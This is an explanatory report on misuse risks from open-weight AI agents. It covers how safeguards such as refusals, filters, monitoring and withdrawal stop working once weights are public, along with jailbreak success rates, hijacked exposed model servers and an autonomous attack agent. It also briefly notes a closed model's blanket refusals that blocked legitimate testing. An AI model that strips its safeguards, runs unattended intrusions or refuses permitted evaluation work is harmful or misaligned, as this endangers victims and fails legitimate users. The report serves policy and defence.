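# AI agents built on open-weight models as a source of hacks, outages and flooded systems

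## Open-weight models, AI agents and what disruptive attacks used to require

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Companies in the United States, France and China have released many such models since 2023, and the best now trail the most capable commercial systems by a few months. Most users write software, summarise documents or do research with these models, but others can use them to try to break into computers.

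The worry is mainly about scale. A person can connect an open-weight model to ordinary software tools, give it a goal and leave many copies to work unattended at the same time. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) argued that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and that AI systems able to run an operation from beginning to end would remove that limit. Withers wrote mostly about conflict between states, but the change could matter more for individuals, who have very little skilled labour to begin with.

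Some people make the stronger claim that one person will soon be able to do what once needed a government. Whether they are right depends partly on which attacks needed a government, and the history is mixed. Students and teenagers knocked out large parts of the internet decades before language models existed. Other operations took state agencies months or years, and some of those cut off far fewer people.

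### Models, agents and harnesses

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can then run the model. Training is the expensive part. A study by the American research institute RAND (2024) on protecting such files from theft cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who downloads a published model therefore pays only to run it, not to train it.

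Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models run on servers that the developers control. Customers send text in and get text back, but they don't receive the file of weights. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek or Kimi, they can copy that file. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, has pointed out that users can run such a model on their own or rented machines, which protects their data and also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

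Open weights differ slightly from open source, although news reports often mix the terms. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard University, Lambert (2026) reserved "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the training. Few developers release both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker can use a working model without knowing how the developer made it.

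Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but not everyone can run them at home. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Running a model that large requires owning or renting powerful hardware, or paying a hosting company. Smaller open-weight models run on a laptop but can do less.

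An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reacting to the results. Suppose an online shop's payment page stops working. If the owner describes the problem to a chatbot, it will suggest likely causes. An agent will open the error logs, change a line of code, reload the page, see that it now fails in a different way, and try something else. Mozilla estimated that by September 2026 closed models could handle tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours, with open-weight models about four months behind.

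The model alone only produces text. A harness is the software around it that turns the text into actions. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, keeps notes during long tasks, and can start fifty copies of the model, each with a separate task. In the shop example, the harness gives the agent access to the logs and lets it reload the page. Developers publish harnesses too. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3, it included tools for running agents at scale, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported.

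### Intrusion, outage and flooding

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Suppose a clinic's booking website lets any logged-in patient see other patients' records. This flaw may cause no harm for years. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, such as a small program that goes through the clinic's records and copies them. Finding a vulnerability and building a reliable exploit are separate jobs, and for complicated software the second can take longer.

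This report covers intrusions, outages and flooding. An intrusion means getting into a system without permission, whether to steal, spy, alter something or wait to act later. In an outage, a service stops working for the people who rely on it. Attackers can cause one from inside, by breaking the system after an intrusion, or from outside, by sending it more traffic than it can handle. Security specialists call both denial of service. Flooding means sending more requests, reports or submissions than a system or its staff can process. A benefits office that receives 50,000 plausible but false applications may be unable to pay anyone even if its website still works.

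These harms require very different abilities. An intruder has to find a way into a network and then usually more ways to get deeper into it, often while avoiding notice. Overloading a website from outside requires only a great deal of traffic. Flooding an office requires submissions that a clerk cannot reject at a glance, which used to mean that a person had to write them. The claim that AI "lets anyone carry out cyberattacks" does not distinguish between these harms, although each has a quite different history.

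### RAND's scale of attackers

For its study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacking operations into five categories of "operational capacity". Each category sets an upper limit on the people, time and money behind one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applied the same categories to the theft of research ideas.

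| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
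| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, other state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
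| OC5, top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

Each category requires far more work than the one below it. If "several" means four, an OC2 operation takes one person four weeks and an OC3 operation takes about 170 working weeks, some forty times as much. An OC4 operation takes 5,200, about thirty times as much as OC3. States also spread the cost of their tools over many operations, so later attacks cost them far less than the first. RAND noted that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. It also cited figures that indicate the scale of state cyber programs: 231 operations by US spy agencies in 2011, and North Korean spending on cyber operations of perhaps $400 million to $800 million a year.

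OC3 describes the capability of ten experienced people with a million dollars, and many famous criminal groups fall into it. Government-level capability begins at OC4. A tool that moved a lone hacker from OC2 to OC3 would therefore give that person the powers of a criminal syndicate, which is alarming, but not those of a government.

The scale has limits as a guide to disruptive attacks. RAND designed it for theft, where success means reaching one valuable file. It combines money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into a single number, and RAND describes its categories as thresholds on a continuum. Most importantly, it ranks operations by what goes into them, and a higher-ranked operation does not necessarily do more damage.

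### Large outages by individuals

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another, onto the early internet. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it kept copying itself onto machines that already had it until they slowed to a halt, and administrators cut whole institutions off the network while they cleaned up. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that number began as a rough guess. Morris received probation, community service and a fine.

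Twelve years later, in February 2000, a fifteen-year-old near Montreal named Michael Calce, who called himself "Mafiaboy", made some of the best-known commercial websites in the world unreachable, including eBay, CNN, Amazon and Yahoo, then one of the most visited sites on the web. He took over poorly protected computers elsewhere, many of them at universities, and used software that other people had written to make them all send traffic to one site at a time. This did not require him to break into the sites' own systems. The sites came back within hours.

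The Mirai botnet of 2016 followed the same pattern with much more traffic. A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices that one operator controls. Three young Americans, one of them a student at Rutgers University, built theirs from home routers and internet-connected cameras whose owners had never changed the factory password. At its peak it held around 600,000 devices. The three had started in the business of attacking and protecting servers for the video game Minecraft. At the end of September one of them published the code. Three weeks later, other people used a botnet built from it to attack what they thought was Sony's PlayStation network. The attack overwhelmed Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, and many users in the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other services for much of a day.

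None of these people had state backing, and on RAND's scale they would rank at OC1 or OC2. They could cause so much disruption because a program that could take over one poorly secured machine could take over a hundred thousand. But they could not control the effects. Morris lost control of his worm within hours, and the attackers who hit Dyn were trying to hit a games network. The victims recovered fairly quickly, since overloading a server does not destroy anything on it.

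The people who brought down Dyn did not have to create Mirai, because its makers had given it away. Published, working software has lowered the skill needed for crude attacks since at least Calce's time, and open-weight models are among the many tools an unskilled attacker can now download.

### Operations that took a state

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is the standard example of a disruptive attack that required great resources. It targeted the industrial controllers running uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, changing the machines' speed so that they wore out or broke while showing the operators normal readings. It used four zero-days, which are vulnerabilities not yet known to the software's maker. The security company Symantec estimated that the code alone took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. The attackers also had intelligence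 about the exact equipment in a guarded underground plant and, according to press accounts, similar centrifuges to rehearse on. Reporters and most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 needed less exotic technology but long preparation. Russian military hackers had entered the office networks of three regional electricity companies months earlier, through emails with infected attachments. They then collected passwords, reached the systems that control the grid, and learned how to operate three different sets of control software. On the day, they opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and damaged equipment that engineers would need for the repair. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. The attackers also used a simpler method, flooding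 the companies' call centres with calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

A year and a half later, in June 2017, the same Russian military unit released NotPetya through an update to accounting software that Ukrainian businesses used. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but Withers notes that it offered no way to recover them. It spread well beyond Ukraine and caused more than $10 billion in damage. A state's attack can be as imprecise as an individual's, and once NotPetya was loose, the unit could not direct it any better than Morris could direct his worm. The skilled work came before the release, when the unit compromised a trusted supplier and used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

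The two groups differed in how much skilled work they could do, not in how many people they affected. More people lost access to websites in the attack on Dyn than lost electricity in western Ukraine. Individuals could already cause crude disruption that was brief, poorly aimed, and strongest where victims had left systems exposed. They could not keep up skilled work for months against a defended target, or do it against hundreds of targets at once.

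One exception is Lapsus$, a loose group whose members included British teenagers, which stole source code from Microsoft in 2022, largely by tricking or bribing people with access. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several routes as feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems and the deception of staff. Such routes work mainly because of failures on the defender's side. Determined amateurs have always had some chance against a strong organisation, but they had trouble getting that chance often enough.

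RAND's scores rate the likelihood that a single operation succeeds, and RAND noted that the likelihood of at least one success is higher with many attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a success rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that fails against one up-to-date system will fail against the next. Still, somebody who can make 300 careful attempts has a better chance than somebody who can make three, and until recently each careful attempt took a skilled person days or weeks.

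### What was scarce

The need for expertise is the most obvious reason such operations were out of most people's reach. Stuxnet required knowledge of Windows, industrial controllers and centrifuges, and few people understand all three. RAND's OC4 teams draw on several professions for this reason. A lone attacker could buy or download a finished tool, as Calce did, but was stuck when the tool did not fit the target.

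Disruptive attacks also required labour, which discussions of AI and hacking often overlook. Much of an intrusion is tedious work, such as reading configuration files, trying passwords in one place after another, sorting through stolen documents and recording what worked. Each new target added more of it. In the Ukrainian operation, the attackers had to learn three control systems because they targeted three companies. An expert working alone could do this for one target, perhaps two.

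Time was also a constraint, because extra staff can speed up an operation only to a point. The attackers in Ukraine spent more than half a year inside the networks, and each month gave defenders more time to notice them. Withers points to the same constraint in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where cyberattacks played a modest role. Planners have to start complex operations long before they know exactly when, or whether, they will want them.

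Attackers also need infrastructure: computers to work from that do not lead back to them, access bought or stolen in advance, and somewhere to test. RAND's categories range from no infrastructure to access that a state has built up over decades. Botnets let individuals avoid part of this requirement. The makers of Mirai, for example, used other people's devices and electricity. But a botnet of cameras can do little besides send traffic, and it could not have run a large AI model.

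The last scarce input is the willingness to take risks. When RAND scored attacks, it considered whether an attacker would accept the costs and dangers, as well as whether the attacker had the ability. Morris, Calce and the makers of Mirai all ended up in court. But foreign military officers have legal cover at home, and many criminal groups live in countries that will not extradite them. Plenty of people with the skill to do serious damage have never wanted to, or have been deterred by the prospect of prison.

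Agents help with some of these inputs more than others. They supply expertise and labour directly, since a model can know about industrial controllers and read configuration files around the clock, and they can save time where the work would otherwise wait for a human. The attacker still has to obtain computers to run them on. Agents cannot make an arrest less damaging to the person arrested, but an attacker who can stay further from the work, or who needs no accomplices who might talk, may judge the risk to be smaller. Withers adds that unreliable AI handicaps careful users more than reckless ones, because an attacker who does not mind collateral damage loses little when the system makes a mistake.

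### Open-weight releases, 2023 to 2026

How much of that expertise and labour anyone can use depends on which models have public weights. The table lists some of the main releases. Its dates up to August 2026 come from Lambert's timeline.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) |
| December 2023 | Mixtral | Mistral (France) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) |
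| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 | Moonshot AI and Zhipu (China) |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (China) |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) |

LLaMA's weights became public partly by accident. Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had put the weights online for everyone. Mistral deliberately released Mixtral through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA noted no single party can control. RAND observed that after either kind of release, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

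Developers have recently begun to address hacking ability before they release a model. Zhipu spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation before releasing GLM-5.3 because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The licence also requires a security review, but only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. Mistral instead trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing the weights, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

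Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most recent case. Moonshot first offered the model through its own services in October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, and TechNode reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot had removed hacking data before the release. The model's general ability is close to that of the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved, and on 3 December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

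## Which checks on misuse disappear when weights are public

A person who asks a closed model for help with a hack is using the developer's computers. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests. It can also filter and record them, ban the account, fix any weakness the user finds and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. All of these checks except the training require control of the machines that run the model. Anyone who downloads public weights can run the model on machines the developer doesn't control.

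### The checks one by one

Trained refusals are the only one of these safeguards stored in the weights. A downloaded copy initially refuses harmful requests as the original did, but anyone who has the file can change it. Refusal training is often easy to reverse, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most users don't need the skill to do this, because one person can publish an altered copy for the rest. Moonshot instead removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. This limits the model's abilities, which is probably harder to reverse than a refusal, though further training could restore some of them.

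Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers can publish filters too, and companies that build honest products on open-weight models may well want them. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But an attacker running a model privately can leave the filter out. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had given it systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. Zhipu can keep screening and monitoring on its own service, but copies run elsewhere have only the trained refusals.

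Monitoring catches misuse that a filter misses, because it covers many requests over time. Asking a model to read one configuration file is ordinary work, but an account that asks for the same file on the servers of two hundred unrelated companies should be investigated. Anthropic (2026) described operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, and said that it shared what it learned with the authorities where appropriate. A developer has no record of how people use a model they have downloaded, so it cannot tell investigators what a suspect did with it.

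Account bans were always a weak check, since a banned user can try to open another account. Developers strengthen bans by asking customers to identify themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their best models for security exploits. Zhipu also restricted access at first, giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That restriction ended when Zhipu published the weights, because people could then run the model without an account that Zhipu could ban.

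Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer fix it for every user. When a closed developer learns of a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, it can fix the model on its own servers, and every customer gets the corrected version. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version, but it can't make users switch, and anyone who wants the old weakness can keep the old file. New versions do not always contain the fix either. *Security Stress Test*, by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak already circulating on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, V4-Pro.

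The last check is withdrawing the model. In June 2026 Anthropic took its most capable models offline within hours of an order from the US government, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Zhipu could not do the same with GLM-5.3. Zhipu and Hugging Face could remove the weights from their own pages, but they could not delete the copies that people have already made. Each copy is complete, works without an internet connection and sends nothing back to the developer. AISI therefore describes the loss of these options as permanent.

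The same permanence is one of the main attractions of open weights. AISI notes that users get a dependable model that no provider can change or retire. A hospital that builds its record-keeping on one need not worry that the developer will discontinue it. But permanence also makes the decision to publish harder, because developers have to judge the model before anyone knows what others will do with it. Somebody may write a better harness six months later, or train the model further on hacking, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The danger from a particular model can still fade while its weights remain public, if software owners fix the flaws it can find before attackers exploit them.

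### Own hardware, a hosting company or a hijacked machine

The developer always loses control, but someone else may still be able to apply some of the checks. Who can do so depends on whose machine runs the model.

| Check | On the user's own hardware | Through a hosting company | On a hijacked machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Until the user removes them | Yes, unless the host offers an altered model | Depends on the owner's model |
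| Filters | Only if the user wants them | If the host adds them | If the owner added them |
| Monitoring | Nobody | The host | The owner, who may not be looking |
| Bans | No account exists | The host can ban, but the user can go to another host | The owner can shut the intruder out |
| Later fixes | If the user installs them | If the host installs them | If the owner installs them |
| Withdrawal | Impossible | One host can stop offering the model | The owner can switch the machine off |

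Running a model on a private machine gives the user the most secrecy but requires the most equipment. GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At one byte each, they take up 700 gigabytes, while the graphics card in a good gaming computer has perhaps 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200, for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill five of them. A server with eight such chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, far more than the $10,000 that RAND allowed for a lone professional hacker's whole operation.

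Renting such a server by the hour makes it affordable. The rental company knows whose card it is charging, but it does not normally monitor what the customer's programs do. After Zhipu released a cheaper model called GLM-5.3-Flash, the software developer jyn warned in *a year to fix security* that anyone could now get cheap models that are capable of dangerous hacking and lack the normal safeguards. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private agents to matter to criminals because they can help with many different tasks, even though no single task holds most criminals back.

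Most people who want to use a large open-weight model will find it easier to pay a hosting company by the token than to run it themselves. The host receives every request, so it can do nearly everything a closed developer can, including filtering requests, keeping logs and banning customers. But several companies may offer the same weights, so a user banned by one host can get the same GLM model from a competitor with looser rules, which a user banned by Anthropic cannot do with Claude. It is unclear how much misuse hosts catch. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, did not test any hosting service, and cautioned that such services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

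Attackers can avoid paying for hardware and being monitored by a hosting company by using a stranger's machine. People who run models at home or at work sometimes accidentally leave them open to the internet. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cited a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own computer. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed model capacity to direct an automated hacking tool. Zenity Labs, a security research group, caught three operators hijacking its decoy servers for similar purposes between March and May.

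In October the security company Symantec described a more ambitious attempt, an agent designed to carry out a full cyberattack without human intervention (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looks like an unprotected AI service and records what visitors send. The agent's operators sent it their complete instructions, expecting a real model to follow them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the model was instructed to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The owner of the hijacked model would have paid for the computing, while the operators stayed anonymous and had no account that anyone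 could ban.

The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not whether their agent could do it. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but most came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed files. Ullrich, of the security training organisation SANS Institute, reports the same kinds of scanning and theft. These reports show large demand for other people's models, but they give much less evidence of how many break-ins result.

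Open weights are only part of that problem. The operators Symantec described also wanted access to companies' paid accounts with commercial models, and some of their instructions tried to stop such a model from refusing. The developer of a closed model can still see the requests from a hijacked account and cut it off, whereas only the owner of a hijacked self-hosted model can notice, perhaps because the machine has become slow. An owner who left the server open by mistake is probably not reading its logs. However, the attacker can only use whatever model the owner could fit on the machine, and may lose access at any moment.

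### How often GLM's safeguards worked

Even the refusals that come with a downloaded model may not cover much hacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as published, giving it 30 requests about cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated the test with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

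The results changed completely when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from a test called ExploitBench. The model received a known vulnerability in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and had to develop an exploit for it over as many as 300 messages. It never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nobody frames the request as malicious. Security professionals also develop exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is, and the task alone does not show who is asking. CAISI called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since users can also remove the refusals.

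SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, got a similar result. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Those refusals are reassuring about misuse, but they also prevented an honest tester from using the model for this work. AISI said safeguards had barely impeded its own tests of recent open-weight models, apart from occasional refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro.

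*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the newer GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attempts did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, and they chose both the tests and the comparison. jyn also mentioned this financial motive, but thought Anthropic was right in this case. The government tests of GLM-5.2 by CAISI and AISI, which don't sell models, are consistent with the general finding. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on which requests and techniques the researchers picked.

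The difference is larger than even a 64% success rate suggests, because a user with a private copy can keep trying all day, and each failed attempt takes only a few seconds of computing. On a closed service, every failed attempt leaves a record and may get the account banned.

CAISI tested the American models with all the filters that ordinary customers face and GLM-5.2 with none added, because that is how people would use each of them in practice. This is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse. It is weaker evidence about whether Zhipu trained its model carelessly, because comparisons like these don't separate the quality of the refusal training from the effect of the filters, and a closed model without its filters might also do worse.

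### Closed models are jailbroken and misused too

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models also help criminals. The operations in Anthropic's report all used Claude, a closed model. Davies said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, although the open-weight ones were about fifteen times easier to break.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows how much the safeguards of four closed models vary. The nonprofit ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. It then estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find one. The estimate for xAI's Grok 4.5 was $24 in the cyber area and $58 across all the areas tested.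 For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in these two models but none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI says an expert could find many more jailbreaks, about ten times as many for some models. It also held some attacks back, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be more vulnerable than they appear. Still, $24 would deter hardly anyone, which makes it difficult to assume that closed models are safe. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the weakest capable model matters most. This applies to both closed and open models.

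The remaining difference is what the developer can do after a jailbreak. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found already has a known defence, which xAI and Google can add to their services for all customers. Zhipu can't do this for the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people run. Closed developers can also catch an attack while it is under way. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that a user might get one forbidden answer out of Fable 5 with careful wording, but that hiding a network takeover that takes 32 steps and 100 million tokens would be much harder. FAR.AI's prices measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, not the chance of completing a long operation before the developer notices.

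This advantage depends on the developer watching for misuse. Anthropic's report covers only the operations Anthropic detected, and some others presumably went unnoticed. But when Anthropic did detect an operation, it could interrupt it and use what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had been running an open-weight model on their own server, they could have continued until a victim or the police found them.

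## How well open-weight models carry out attacks in tests

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the main limit is what the model can do. Government institutes and research companies measure this by giving models hacking tasks on isolated computers. In June 2026, the best open-weight model stalled about a third of the way through a simulated company network. By the end of the year, another open-weight model could sometimes take over a small simulated company network from beginning to end. It failed most of the time, and no human defender was trying to stop it.

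### How researchers calculate capability lag

Capability lag is how many months the best open-weight model is behind closed models. To measure it, researchers give the same tasks to an open-weight model and several older closed models. They find the earliest closed model that did about as well and count the months between the two release dates.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On a set of short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

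The figure usually gives the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is smallest. If no open-weight model better than GLM-5.2 had come out that summer, the lag would have grown to seven months by September. A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart two models are in ability. Four months matters little when closed models are improving slowly, but it mattered a good deal in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

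### AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The four-month figure comes from the study that AISI published in July 2026. It used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorted the tasks by the kind of person who could normally solve them:

| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
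|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | One to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | More than ten years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels, though the comparison at the expert level is rough because it included only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

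AISI also tested the models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. The range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

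GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. A better harness might help with planning but probably could not supply a missing skill, so the cause matters for predicting misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

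AISI summed up these results as a lag of four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from the short tasks and the seven-month figure from the simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs in pairs, on short tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so what it paid may have differed.

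At these prices, one Opus run on the network costs as much as 70 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but repeated runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours and would finish the job. On average, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell far short of finishing it.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on exploit building

In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 of 32 on the same network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

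Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that network, succeeding in three of ten runs in the spring, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 followed with two of ten. Kimi K3 first completed the attack only about three months after Mythos Preview, but by then the two most reliable closed models were succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which GLM-5.2 had never refused. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent vulnerabilities. For each one, a model earns credit for up to 16 results, from making the program crash to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32% without once getting its own code to run. The best American models averaged 76.2% and got their code to run for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities,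 as reported by Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The Decoder suggested that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain this weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer that copied Claude's answers in bulk would collect few about exploits. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

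Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 hacking tasks to practise on during training, Axios reported. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own tests, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). In July CAISI had measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

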